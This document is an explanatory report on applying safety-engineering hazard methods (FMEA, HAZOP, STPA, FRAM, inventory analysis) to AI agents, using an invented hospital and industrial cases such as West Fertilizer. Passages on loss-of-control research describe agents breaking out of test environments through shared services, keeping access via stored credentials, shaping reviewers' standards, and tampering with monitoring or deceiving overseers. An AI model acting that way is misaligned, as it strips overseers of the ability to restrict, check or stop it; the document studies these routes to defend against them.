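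These were first impressions from people who had not tried the methods on their own systems, and only two of the 30 were engineers. The interviews took place in summer 2022, before ChatGPT and well before most companies had agents to review. The interviews are better evidence about obstacles inside companies than about whether FMEA finds hazards.

In a follow-up paper, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) carried out the analyses themselves on a text-to-image system. They first ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems. They then ran a separate FMEA on each of three stages and found 22 failure modes in preparing the training data, 14 in combining the image model with its filters, and 11 in a film-maker's use of the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops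 and interviews.

They did not need details of the model's inner workings to do this. They found that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. The finished product would then work less well for artists from those groups. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. Tests of the finished model could easily miss it unless the testers already knew which words to try.

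The study is still a proof of concept. The analysts had some training in the methods, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published research because most of the predicted failures could not be compared with actual events. Even if the problems on such a list are real, the list may omit one that later harms someone.

Chambers's work comes from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, and was funded by HSE, but according to the slides its conclusions are not necessarily HSE policy. Chambers proposes adapting four methods together: HAZOP, FMECA (FMEA with an added ranking of how critical each failure is), fault trees and layer of protection analysis. His HAZOP sheet adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one entry the factory vehicle mistakes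 a reflective floor for open space, and in another it is too confident that it can clear an obstacle.

Some of these words would improve the hospital's study. By applying "overconfidence" to the content of a note, the team would find the case where the agent has saved a doctor's guess as a diagnosis. With "drift", they would find the case where a note changes slightly each time the agent summarises it. A team could have found both with the standard words, but probably less quickly. But a team using only AI-specific words would be looking for problems that people already associate with AI, and might never ask about an ordinary error such as a note in the wrong file.

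Chambers's conclusion that the case study provides "practical evidence" for the adapted methods seems too strong, because he labels the worksheets conceptual and doesn't compare them with accidents or another team's analysis. Elsewhere he is more cautious, calling the adapted methods only an initial step and suggesting that they could help with regulatory expectations for simple AI systems.

Pan and colleagues' September 2026 paper covers newer systems. Its FMEA table has 12 failure modes, including information lost as agents pass work to one another and tests that break out of their intended environment. For these breakouts, the paper recommends lists of approved destinations, checks that each target is the intended one, and automatic isolation. It cites this summer's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, so the breakout entry records a known failure and does not show that FMEA would have predicted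 it. The table is still a good starting list for a hospital team that has never done this before.

### Do the methods suit AI systems?

HAZOP teams usually work from a frozen design, but AI systems change often. Pan and colleagues address this by tying the evidence to the exact configuration under review. If anyone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow, the organisation documents the change and retests whatever it affects. The invented hospital can do this for the model because its contract lets it keep the reviewed version. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, adds a category for retraining, updates and wider use that outpace the safeguards. An FMEA or HAZOP team could use that category too.

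Memory is more difficult because each of the agent's 5,000 daily notes can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same. Chambers warns that reassessing a system periodically, or after set triggers, can miss some risks that vary over time. Repeating the HAZOP every year is therefore not enough for the notes, and somebody should read a sample of them every week.

A HAZOP also needs a clear design intent, which makes it hard to apply to the model's output, because "write a helpful letter" is not a clear intent. The nodes around the model can have much clearer ones. The hospital can state precisely who may receive a letter, which records the agent may search and how long a note should last. If the team cannot agree on what a node should do, that disagreement belongs in the hazard log too. Such disagreements may be common, as one researcher in the 2022 interviews said it was very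 difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system.

Both methods are weaker against attackers. An occurrence score makes sense for a part that wears out at a fairly steady rate, but someone who finds a way to plant false notes will use it as often as it works. An attacker can also combine several small weaknesses, which teams will tend to miss when examining one failure at a time. Teams can add deliberate action to the list of causes, as in the "as well as" row above, and stop using occurrence scores to lower the priority of those entries. They will still need security specialists to test the system by attacking it.

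The most serious objection is that a general-purpose model has no complete list of functions. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, argues that hazard analysis built on a fixed list such as "navigate" and "lift" fundamentally fails when users can ask for anything. Such strong wording helps the paper's case for its own alternative, but participants in the 2022 interviews raised much the same problem. One said that in large models the boundaries between functions "are not there anymore". When Koessler and Schuett selected ten techniques for assessing catastrophic risks, they excluded those originally developed for hardware reliability. Neither FMEA nor HAZOP is among the ten.

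The usual reply is to analyse the system around the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues that hazard analysis suits applications built on machine learning and can guide safeguards for the whole system as well as the model. The text-to-image study is some evidence for this, since the researchers found plausible failures without examining the model's internals. The reply works for most of the invented hospital's system. The agent can affect patients only through a handful of tools, and the team can examine each one, even though nobody can list everything staff might ask the agent.

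This method works least well for the tool that runs code. "Run code" looks like one function on a worksheet, but it covers almost anything a computer can do. The team can't list every program the agent might write, so it should list the files, accounts, and network connections that any program could reach from there, along with any shared services that connect to something else. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents got out through shared services, and a worksheet entry with only the words "runs code in an isolated environment" would not have revealed that route.

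## Examining control and feedback with STPA and related methods

An FMEA team looks for parts that fail, and a HAZOP team looks for flows that depart from the design. But an accident can happen while every part does what its designers asked, as with the rental cars on the ferry. Leveson and Thomas also describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors that reported touchdown were on the landing legs, and they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

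### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, treats accidents like this as failures of control. In her model, STAMP, a controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. The controller gives instructions, called control actions, to a process and learns the results through feedback. To choose its actions, it needs an accurate picture of the process and a sensible decision rule. Control can be lost when a part breaks, but also when feedback arrives late, the controller's picture is out of date, or two controllers give conflicting instructions.

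Leveson and Thomas show the practical difference with a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. The best repair was to the software, but someone looking only at the pedals would have bought stronger ones or retrained the pilots.

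*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI that borrows the title of Leveson's book, suggests checking what each controller uses to sense, understand, decide and act. For instance, a company that deploys an AI system monitors it mainly through logs, so if the logs were false, the company could not tell what the system was doing. In the invented hospital, the clinician who reads the agent's letters controls what goes out, but nobody tells them which letters later turned out to be wrong.

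### The four steps of STPA

STPA applies this model before an accident happens. Analysts first agree which losses are unacceptable, such as injury to a patient or a leak of private records. They then list the hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly as system states.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Downward arrows are control actions and upward arrows are feedback. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send an instruction, since the person or program below may ignore it or never receive it. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, what it must know to carry them out, and what feedback would provide that information. Sometimes the drawing alone shows that a controller has no way of knowing when to act, or that feedback goes to someone who can't do anything about it.

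In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller:

- does not give the control action
- gives it when it shouldn't, or gives it wrongly
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Every answer must include the context in which the action is unsafe, because engineers would not have designed an action that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when someone needs it. This is good protection against latent failures.

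Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to loss scenarios, which describe how it could happen. They also consider cases where the controller gives the right instruction but the process doesn't carry it out. To include attacks, they ask how an adversary could forge, block or alter each signal. They then turn the scenarios into design requirements.

### Deleting the hospital's expired logs

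In the invented hospital, the records office is responsible for deleting the 50,000 logs that pass the 730-day limit each day. The office starts a deletion job each evening and stops it before the morning clinics, because the job slows everything else down.

Two hazards matter here: the familiar one of records kept too long and open to access, and the loss of logs that the hospital still needs. The records office can cause either one:

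| Type | Unsafe control action | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The office does not start the job when logs have passed 730 days | The store grows by 50,000 conversations a day, and a thief could take more |
| Given wrongly | The office runs the job with a limit of 73 days when the rule is 730 | The hospital loses 32.85 million conversations it should have kept |
| Wrong time or order | The office starts the job before the complaints team has marked the logs it needs | Nobody can find out how a patient's letter came to state the wrong dose |
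| Wrong duration | The office stops the job each morning when it has deleted only 30,000 logs | A backlog grows by 20,000 a day, or 7.3 million in a year |

If deletion were a single command with no duration, the analysts would mark the last row "not applicable", but they would still have to consider a late or missing command in the other rows.

In one possible loss scenario for the "not given" row, the IT department starts moving every log older than a year into a cheaper archive to save money. The records office decides each evening whether to run the job by looking at a list of expired logs, but the list covers only the main database. The list is now always empty, so the staff believe nothing has expired and don't run the job. After 100 days, the archive holds 5 million expired conversations, even though the archive and the list both work and the staff have followed their instructions.

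The analysts could derive a requirement that the records office receive, each day, the age of the oldest log in every place where the hospital keeps logs, and that it treat a missing figure as a fault. The office would then see a log aged 731 days as soon as one appeared in the archive. The figure would also help if the office ran the job correctly but a backup restored the deleted logs. It would not help with a copy that nobody had told the office about.

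A HAZOP team could also have found that logs were kept too long by applying the guide word "late" to deletion. Analysts using STPA would also examine who should have noticed and what they would have needed to see.

### Google's quota program

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain that the engineers' older methods allowed each service a small budget of errors. That worked for web pages that occasionally failed to load, but the company wanted to allow no privacy breaches or data loss.

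The main example is a program that adjusts quotas, the computing resources each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program reduces the quota. Reducing it below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. The engineers had already given a lot of attention to how the program calculated reductions, but much less to the usage figures it received. Those figures were the result of complicated arithmetic on data from several collectors. If a figure came out too low, the program would work exactly as designed and still cut a healthy service's quota below what it needed.

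In 2021, a Google program that calculates quotas received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of it. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. The delay could work as a barrier only if someone knew about the pending reduction, which was a latent hazard during those weeks.

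Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes engineer-weeks of work and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. They do not say how many analyses there were, or how many of the scenarios an ordinary design review would have caught. It is also unclear whether they analysed the quota program before or after its outage, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

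*STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) describes a Google engineer who has spent five years applying STPA and a related accident-investigation method to dozens of critical internal systems. Google probably wouldn't keep paying for this work if it didn't benefit from it, although all of this evidence comes from staff who use or teach the method.

### What AI developers' published frameworks leave out

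*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to coding agents working inside an AI company. The aim was to find ways staff could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is generic, and the paper assumes it already has monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for at least some agents.

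They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine how the company governs its agents. STECA suits systems that analysts know only from a description. It starts from a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who controls what, with what authority and feedback. The analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

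AI developers don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Where these sources didn't address a governance question, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. The method's second pass compares the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and classifies each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each unknown becomes a disclosure request to the developer.

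The resulting model has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and a feedback channel. The first pass found about 50 items where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, so the items about those controls mostly concern whether they are adequate. For example, one item is whether a delay of about 30 minutes before human review is short enough for agents that act quickly.

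The sources give much less detail about who is in charge. Four control actions have no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The sources also don't identify who writes the rules enforced by the company's access controls, list of permitted commands, automated code tests and restricted environments. An access control can work correctly and still enforce an outdated rule. At the invented hospital, for example, the software still grants the forgotten permission to change prescriptions because the old trial's rules allowed it.

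The sources used by Carlucci and colleagues name nobody who can pause or restrict an AI model already in use when confidence in it drops. Carlucci and colleagues also report a broader imbalance in authority, in which a safety officer may allow temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit but no counterpart may cut back a deployment. That claim is too strong, because another row of their own model lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, their model lists no feedback channel for either of the officer's powers, so even an officer with authority to restrict an AI model has no specified way of learning when to do so.

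These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may well have internal owners for all of these tasks, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. The gaps still matter to a hospital buying a model, because the hospital cannot see the companies' internal arrangements. The hospital can ask its supplier who has the authority to withdraw the model and what would prompt them to do it.

### Late commands and gradual drift

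Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers in their STPA: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent itself. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the team recognises the danger but has to wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. They wrote before OpenAI disclosed its July incident, in which the leaders handling an outage did not know what other staff had noticed in May.

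In another of their scenarios, someone withdraws an agent's permission, but the agent keeps its access through a credential that the system issued earlier and stored. This applies to the hospital's old permission, so when the hospital repeats its dummy-prescription test, it should use a session opened before the withdrawal.

Analysts use STPA to find flaws in the control structure. They use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) when the structure is sound but ordinary variation in people's work gradually weakens it. In FRAM, they describe each activity by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. When one activity's output feeds into another, variation can spread between them, and several acceptable variations can add up to a bad result.

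Carlucci and colleagues examined six activities, from writing code to setting policy, and found four patterns. The broadest is drift, in which exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers have to review more and more code. Each change is reasonable by itself, but all of them loosen control because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. A new model creates a gap in control more suddenly, because it can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

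The other two patterns concern the agent's influence on the people and tests that check it. Over months, agents write a growing share of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge what is normal, so an agent's regular mistakes can become part of the standard. The agent also explains each change it makes, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only that the code matches it. The hospital's clinicians could easily do the same if the agent attached a reason to every dose in a letter.

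There is less evidence for these patterns than for the gaps in the documents. FRAM requires analysts to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions to work from. They say they have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice. They also dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

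Their suggestions for measuring drift are still useful and easy to adopt. A hospital could count its permission exceptions each month, record how old each one is, and track how long it takes someone to act on an alert.

### Cost

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods. The engineer-weeks Google spends on STPA may cost little compared with a major outage, but a hospital may have no engineer to spare for even one week. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, describes the company adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software. This suggests that the full method was laborious even at Google.

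In the coding-agent study, seven control actions led to 22 unsafe control actions, which led to about 250 loss scenarios. At the same rate, a system with 20 control actions would have roughly 700 loss scenarios. The researchers used a language model to generate the scenarios and a separate instance of it to group them into the 35 general types they list. This saves labour, but they warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

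Most organisations would do better to start small. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning with an abstract diagram, which gives quicker results. The invented hospital could draw its whole control structure in an afternoon or two, then analyse only the actions that delete data, grant access or stop the agent.

### Dependence on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods and say the methods still depend on such judgements but make them open to audit. This is a fair defence if somebody does audit them, but in a small hospital the person who draws the control structure may be the only one who studies it.

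STPA has some protection against individual mistakes. Leveson and Thomas note that an analyst who wrongly labels a control action as feedback will usually find the same scenario later, when looking at missing or delayed feedback. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sets out a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to guide beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. But in an earlier tutorial, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), he says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

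Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This claim covers the ways a listed action can be unsafe, but analysts may still leave actions off the list. If nobody puts the hospital's archive on the diagram, analysts will miss it even if they check the main database against all four types.

AI agents are harder to analyze because they may act outside the role the diagram gives them. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a capable agent can act on any level of the hierarchy above it, for example by tampering with monitoring or deceiving the people in charge. STPA can include this if analysts treat the agent as a possible adversary when they write scenarios. FRAM can't easily do so because it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

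### No probabilities

Neither STPA nor FRAM estimates how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas argue that such calculations assume failures occur randomly, which is reasonable for a valve but not for software or people. Carlucci and colleagues add that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control to count, and that estimates from public documents would seem more precise than they are.

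Those are good reasons not to invent numbers, but a reviewer with 250 scenarios still has to decide where to start. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This would hardly help in the coding-agent study, because seven of the eight hazards can lead to the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to developers, who have the incident histories and monitoring data.

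The hospital is in a better position for at least some of its scenarios, because it can count how often the records office receives no figure from one of the log stores and how many expired logs are still there when someone checks. It will have much more trouble estimating the chance that a thief gets in while those logs are there.

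## Listing what the system stores

The hospital may never have a good estimate of how likely a theft is, but it can count what a thief could take. FMEA, HAZOP and STPA all start from something the system does, such as a function, a flow or a control action, so a team using them can miss a store where nothing happens for months. Process-safety engineers, who try to prevent fires, explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants, also list what a site holds.

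### Accidents as escaped energy

Such a list is based on the idea that accidents happen when energy gets out of control. The NASA memorandum *Recording and Cataloging Hazards Information* (Stein, 1974) describes an attempt to learn from past accident reports. These often blurred causes and effects, and words like "fire" and "collision" mostly described how an accident looked. The memorandum instead classes hazards by the energy involved, which may be kinetic, potential, chemical, electrical or nuclear.

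An accident needs a source of energy and a mechanism that releases it, which Stein compares to a lock and key. A pressurised tank might release its energy because of a bad weld or because a technician opens the wrong valve. Stein calls the bad weld an unsafe condition, which comes from design or manufacturing, and the technician's mistake an unsafe act, which comes from faulty procedures or supervision.

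NASA's index has four main classes. High-energy components, such as pressure vessels and explosives, contain energy themselves. High-energy environments, such as lightning or engine vibration, expose the system to energy from its surroundings. Low-energy phenomena, such as fumes and corrosion, harm only things that are sensitive to them. The last class, critical energy needs, covers harm from energy that runs short or can't meet demand, as when a car loses its brake fluid and can't stop.

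To use the index, analysts read the drawings and specifications to find the energy sources, then look for release mechanisms with FMEA or a similar method. Finally, they write checklist questions about keeping each source and its release mechanism apart. This order suits latent hazards because analysts list each source before they have to imagine what could go wrong with it.

Stein also says that there is by definition no hazard if either the source or the mechanism is missing. This rule is risky for a reviewer, who may have failed to think of the mechanism. Under Guide 51's wider definition, the store is a hazard with or without a mechanism, so the reviewer can enter it with the release mechanism blank and ask someone else to fill it in.

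Energy trace and barrier analysis adds the barriers and the people or property at risk, called targets. O'Reilly's *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a chapter from a system-safety textbook, defines an incident as an unwanted flow of energy. The incident becomes an accident if the barriers are inadequate and the flow strikes a target.

At the invented hospital, the source could be the conversation logs, and the targets could be the patients named in them. One path runs from the main database through an administrator's account to the internet, with a password and the export alarm as barriers. Another starts at the backup copy, which may have a different password and no alarm. Tracing each path separately shows that a barrier on one does not block the other.

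### How regulators use quantity

Chemical regulators decide how closely to supervise a site partly by how much it holds. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, has two thresholds for each substance it names. Sites that reach the lower one have basic duties, and sites that reach the upper one must also produce a safety report. For chlorine, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode, has four pairs:

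| Type of ammonium nitrate | Lower threshold (tonnes) | Upper threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser that can keep decomposing by itself | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Off-specification material | 10 | 50 |

The lower thresholds for what most people would call the same chemical differ by up to a factor of 500, so the quantity means little until someone has established exactly what the material is.

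The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program has one threshold per substance. EPA (1994) originally set these at 500 to 20,000 pounds for 77 toxic substances and 10,000 pounds for 63 flammable ones. Forsyth County's local copy of the toxic list, *112r toxic list*, gives 2,500 pounds for chlorine, or just over a tonne, which is about a ninth of the EU's lower threshold. The two are not strictly comparable, because the American threshold applies to a single process and the European one to a whole site, but the gap suggests that thresholds depend on judgement as well as chemistry.

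A company above the American threshold has to work out a worst case in which the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe escapes. According to EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration*, the company must assume that a toxic liquid spills into a pool at once and a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes. A tank with 20,000 pounds of gas would therefore release 2,000 pounds a minute.

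SCDHEC's *Accidental releases analyzing worst case scenarios*, guidance from South Carolina's environmental regulator, allows the company to count only administrative controls and passive mitigation as safeguards. An administrative control might be a written rule that keeps a tank half full. Passive mitigation works without people or power, like a wall around the tank that contains a spill. The company can't count alarms or sprinklers, which is sensible in a worst case because the accident might disable them.

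A company can count a written limit on how much a tank holds when it calculates its worst-case release, even though the limit works only if people follow it. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that such limits had been reliable and that giving credit for them could encourage companies to hold less. The company still has to include anything it might add to the tank during an emergency or shutdown.

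The single-vessel rule is more questionable. EPA does not require a company to add together the contents of two vessels connected through a closed valve. A smaller vessel can still be the worst case if it is hotter, under more pressure or nearer the site's boundary. Primatech, a consultancy, reports that EPA has since asked whether sites with many small containers on pallets or racks should count the whole group. Sites should probably count together any containers that one fire could reach.

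### What West Fertilizer's hazard assessment left out

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a farm-supply company in West, Texas, detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) estimates that the company had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in a wood-framed building with plywood bins. Another 100 tons was in a railcar. Two tanks near the building held 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that the company sold as liquid fertiliser.

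The company had 34,000 pounds of ammonia, which was over the 10,000-pound threshold, so it had to review the ammonia's hazards and file a plan with EPA. Its 2011 plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as the major hazards. The plan omitted fire and explosion, even though ammonia can burn when it makes up 15 to 28% of the air. The company did not have to review the ammonium nitrate because EPA's list did not include it.

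EPA considered listing reactive substances such as pure ammonium nitrate in the early 1990s. It put off the decision because it lacked a good technical basis for estimating the off-site effects of an explosion. The original list included high explosives until 1998, when EPA removed them after a legal challenge from the manufacturers. Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate had never been classed as a high explosive.

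OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, had a separate standard for highly hazardous chemicals, but its list also omitted ammonium nitrate. The company claimed a retailer's exemption from this standard for its ammonia, because it earned more than half its income from sales to end users. Some rules did cover the ammonium nitrate. OSHA later cited the company for having no emergency response plan for it, and CSB believes EPA could probably have used a general legal duty to manage dangerous chemicals safely, though EPA did not.

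Under a different law, companies send local planners, the fire department and the state an annual inventory of hazardous chemicals. The company had reported its ammonia every year from 2000, and its 2012 report also included the ammonium nitrate. According to CSB, the detailed version of this form covers each chemical's name, the maximum and average amounts, and how and where the site stores it. The form has no space for how the material could be released, what would prevent that or who lives nearby. A playground, an apartment complex, a nursing home and several schools surrounded the site.

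County officials wrongly believed that a farming exemption covered the company's chemicals, and their emergency plan omitted the site. Some employees did not know that the fertiliser could explode. The inventory report had recorded the right substance and roughly the right amount, but nobody used it to plan for an explosion.

European thresholds would not have helped much. The building and the railcar together held at most 160 US tons (about 145 tonnes), far below the 1,250-tonne threshold for fertiliser grade. The 10-tonne threshold would have applied only if someone had classed the material as off-specification.

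CSB recommended adding ammonium nitrate to EPA's list. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) records that EPA intended to evaluate doing so, but Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters* reports that the next revision of the rule left it out. EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* reports that the agency proposed further changes in February 2026, meant to reduce the burden on facilities.

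CSB argues that a listing would probably have made people more aware of the danger. That seems right, but the ammonia plan shows that a company can carry out a required review and still leave out fire. The lesson for an AI review is to list every store first, whether or not a regulation or supplier's checklist names it, and then work out how each could cause harm.

When the CSB published its report, almost three years after the explosion, the authorities still had three possible causes for the fire: faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson. A reviewer could have counted the ammonium nitrate without knowing which of these would start a fire.

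### Holding less

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, where HAZOP began, argued that the surest way to prevent a large leak is to hold less hazardous material, an idea known by his phrase "what you don't have, can't leak". He was writing after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, where a large cloud of leaking cyclohexane ignited and killed 28 people. Removing the material also removes the need for a barrier, which somebody would otherwise have to maintain and test for as long as the material was there.

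The invented hospital can apply this by cutting the time it keeps conversation logs from 730 days to 30. Deleting the older logs shrinks the store from 36.5 million conversations to 1.5 million (50,000 a day × 30 days), a reduction of about 96%. The reduction doesn't depend on a working export alarm or an estimate of how likely a theft is.

Under the shorter limit, if a patient complained about a wrong dose after six weeks, the hospital would already have deleted the relevant conversation. The hospital could let staff mark conversations to keep for the full 730 days. If they marked 1%, the store would level off at 1.85 million conversations, made up of 365,000 marked and 1.485 million others. Staff might also save private copies of conversations they expect to need. Those copies would be harder to protect than the original store, so the hospital should ask staff what they use old logs for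 before it shortens the limit.

Kletz also recommended replacing a hazardous material with a safer one, or keeping it in a less dangerous form. If the hospital only wants to know how often staff use the agent, it can keep daily totals and delete the conversations. Removing patients' names also reduces the hazard, but by less, because a rare illness and the date of a clinic may be enough to identify someone.

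### An inventory form for the hospital

The hospital's form needs the fields missing from West Fertilizer's inventory report. To find the data stores, the reviewers can start with the system diagram, the backup schedule and the storage bills, since somebody usually still pays for a forgotten database. They should also ask the supplier what it keeps, because its copies will not appear on the hospital's bills.

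This completed form covers four stores, and all its details are invented. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and its knowledge is spread across them.

| Field | Conversation logs | Memory notes | Model weights | Reserved compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Staff questions and the agent's replies, with patients' details | Unfinished work, filed by patient | Whatever the model learned in training | Capacity to run agents |
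| Amount | 36.5 million conversations | 150,000 notes | One model, with no usable measure of what it knows | 1,600 agents, of which 1,120 are idle in normal use |
| Location | Main database and backups | Memory service | Supplier's servers | Rented data centre |
| Who can reach it | Records office, IT department, complaints team | The agent and the IT department | Supplier's staff directly, and every user by asking questions | Anyone whose account can start an agent, and the agents themselves |
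| Release mechanism | A theft, or a search by someone with too much access | A later session uses a false note | A request that draws out dangerous knowledge, or a new tool that makes it usable | A stolen account, or an agent that keeps starting others |
| Barriers | Passwords, and an export alarm with no test on record | Deletion after 30 days, and a clinician who reads each letter | The model's refusals and the supplier's filters | A monthly spending limit |
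| Who could be harmed | Patients, families and staff | The patient whose letter is wrong | Patients, or people outside the hospital | Patients whose letters are late, or organisations the agents reach |
| Can the hospital recall it? | No, once someone has copied it | It can delete the note, but a letter may already have gone out | It can stop using the model, but cannot recall an answer | It can stop the agents, but may be unable to undo what they did |

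The form describes possible harm but not how likely it is. The evidence on accumulating records, on memory and weights, and on spare compute differs a good deal, so reviewers should not treat the four columns as equally serious just because they are the same length.

The entries already show that the spending limit is a poor barrier for compute, because 1,600 agents could do a lot of damage in the first few days of a month before they reached it. A cap on how many agents one account can start would take effect sooner. The 2 million patient records also need a column. The hospital presumably has safeguards for them because they existed before the agent, but the agent gives anyone who can misuse it a new way to reach them.

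### A worst case for the logs

The hospital can apply EPA's worst-case rule to the logs by assuming that the largest store escapes quickly and that no alarm goes off. A quick escape is realistic for data. Suppose each conversation is 10 kilobytes and the thief has a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying all 36.5 million conversations would take about 49 minutes. With 30-day retention, it would take two minutes. In either case, an alarm that depended on someone answering the phone would be little use.

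The reviewers also have to decide what counts as a single vessel. If the hospital divided the logs equally among ten databases, EPA's rule would suggest a worst case of 3.65 million conversations. But dividing the logs wouldn't reduce the worst case if one administrator's account could open all ten databases, because a thief with that password could take everything. The right unit for data is therefore whatever one account can reach, including the backups.

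Passive safeguards are harder to find in software than in a chemical plant. Access controls and download limits are programs that have to keep running with the right settings, so they are closer to a sprinkler than to a wall. Deleting data before the theft comes closest to a passive safeguard. Encryption also comes close if the thief cannot get the key, but a hospital that reads its logs every day has to keep the key somewhere easy to reach.

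### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

An operator may notice a leaking tank because its level falls, but a thief can copy all the hospital's logs and leave the 36.5 million conversations in place. Counting the stored conversations every morning would therefore never reveal a theft. The thief could also sell the same copy many times. Deleting the originals after a theft would not help, so the hospital has to reduce what it stores beforehand.

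The harm from information also doesn't rise steadily with volume. A single conversation about a colleague's psychiatric treatment could do more damage than 100,000 questions about clinic times. One false note among the 150,000 in memory could cause a serious drug error while the rest did no harm. The shorter retention period therefore removes 96% of the conversations but doesn't necessarily remove 96% of the possible harm. The 365,000 marked for complaints might well be the most sensitive conversations stored.

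Chemical regulators deal with a milder version of this problem by setting separate thresholds for different grades of ammonium nitrate. The hospital could likewise divide the logs into clinical conversations, staff matters and routine administration, and give each its own line and retention period. This division would not give the hospital a scientific threshold, because no test shows how many conversations of a given kind are dangerous.

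Ammonium nitrate can decompose if it gets hot enough, but an idle processor does nothing until a person or a program gives it a task. The 1,120 spare agents are therefore dangerous only when given instructions, and the useful barriers control who can instruct them. Compute also belongs in NASA's class of critical energy needs. If a runaway job occupied all 1,600 places, the 480 agents that normally draft letters could not run, and patients might wait for results.

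Model weights fit the comparison worst. The hospital cannot halve the danger by holding half a model, and the size of the file is a poor measure of how much information about poisons or computer security it contains. For weights, the "amount" entry on the form can only record that the reviewers don't know, so they will have to rely on tests of what the model can do.

Even in its own field, the energy model had to be interpreted broadly. Stein includes dirt on a lens partly because putting it there takes energy. By that reasoning almost any problem involves energy, so the model can't predict much. It is better as a prompt for finding hazards, which is how construction firms now use it with their workers.

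### What the inventory is still good for

An inventory makes reviewers look at things nobody is using. For example, an old backup has its own line on the form, even though a what-if group might never mention it.

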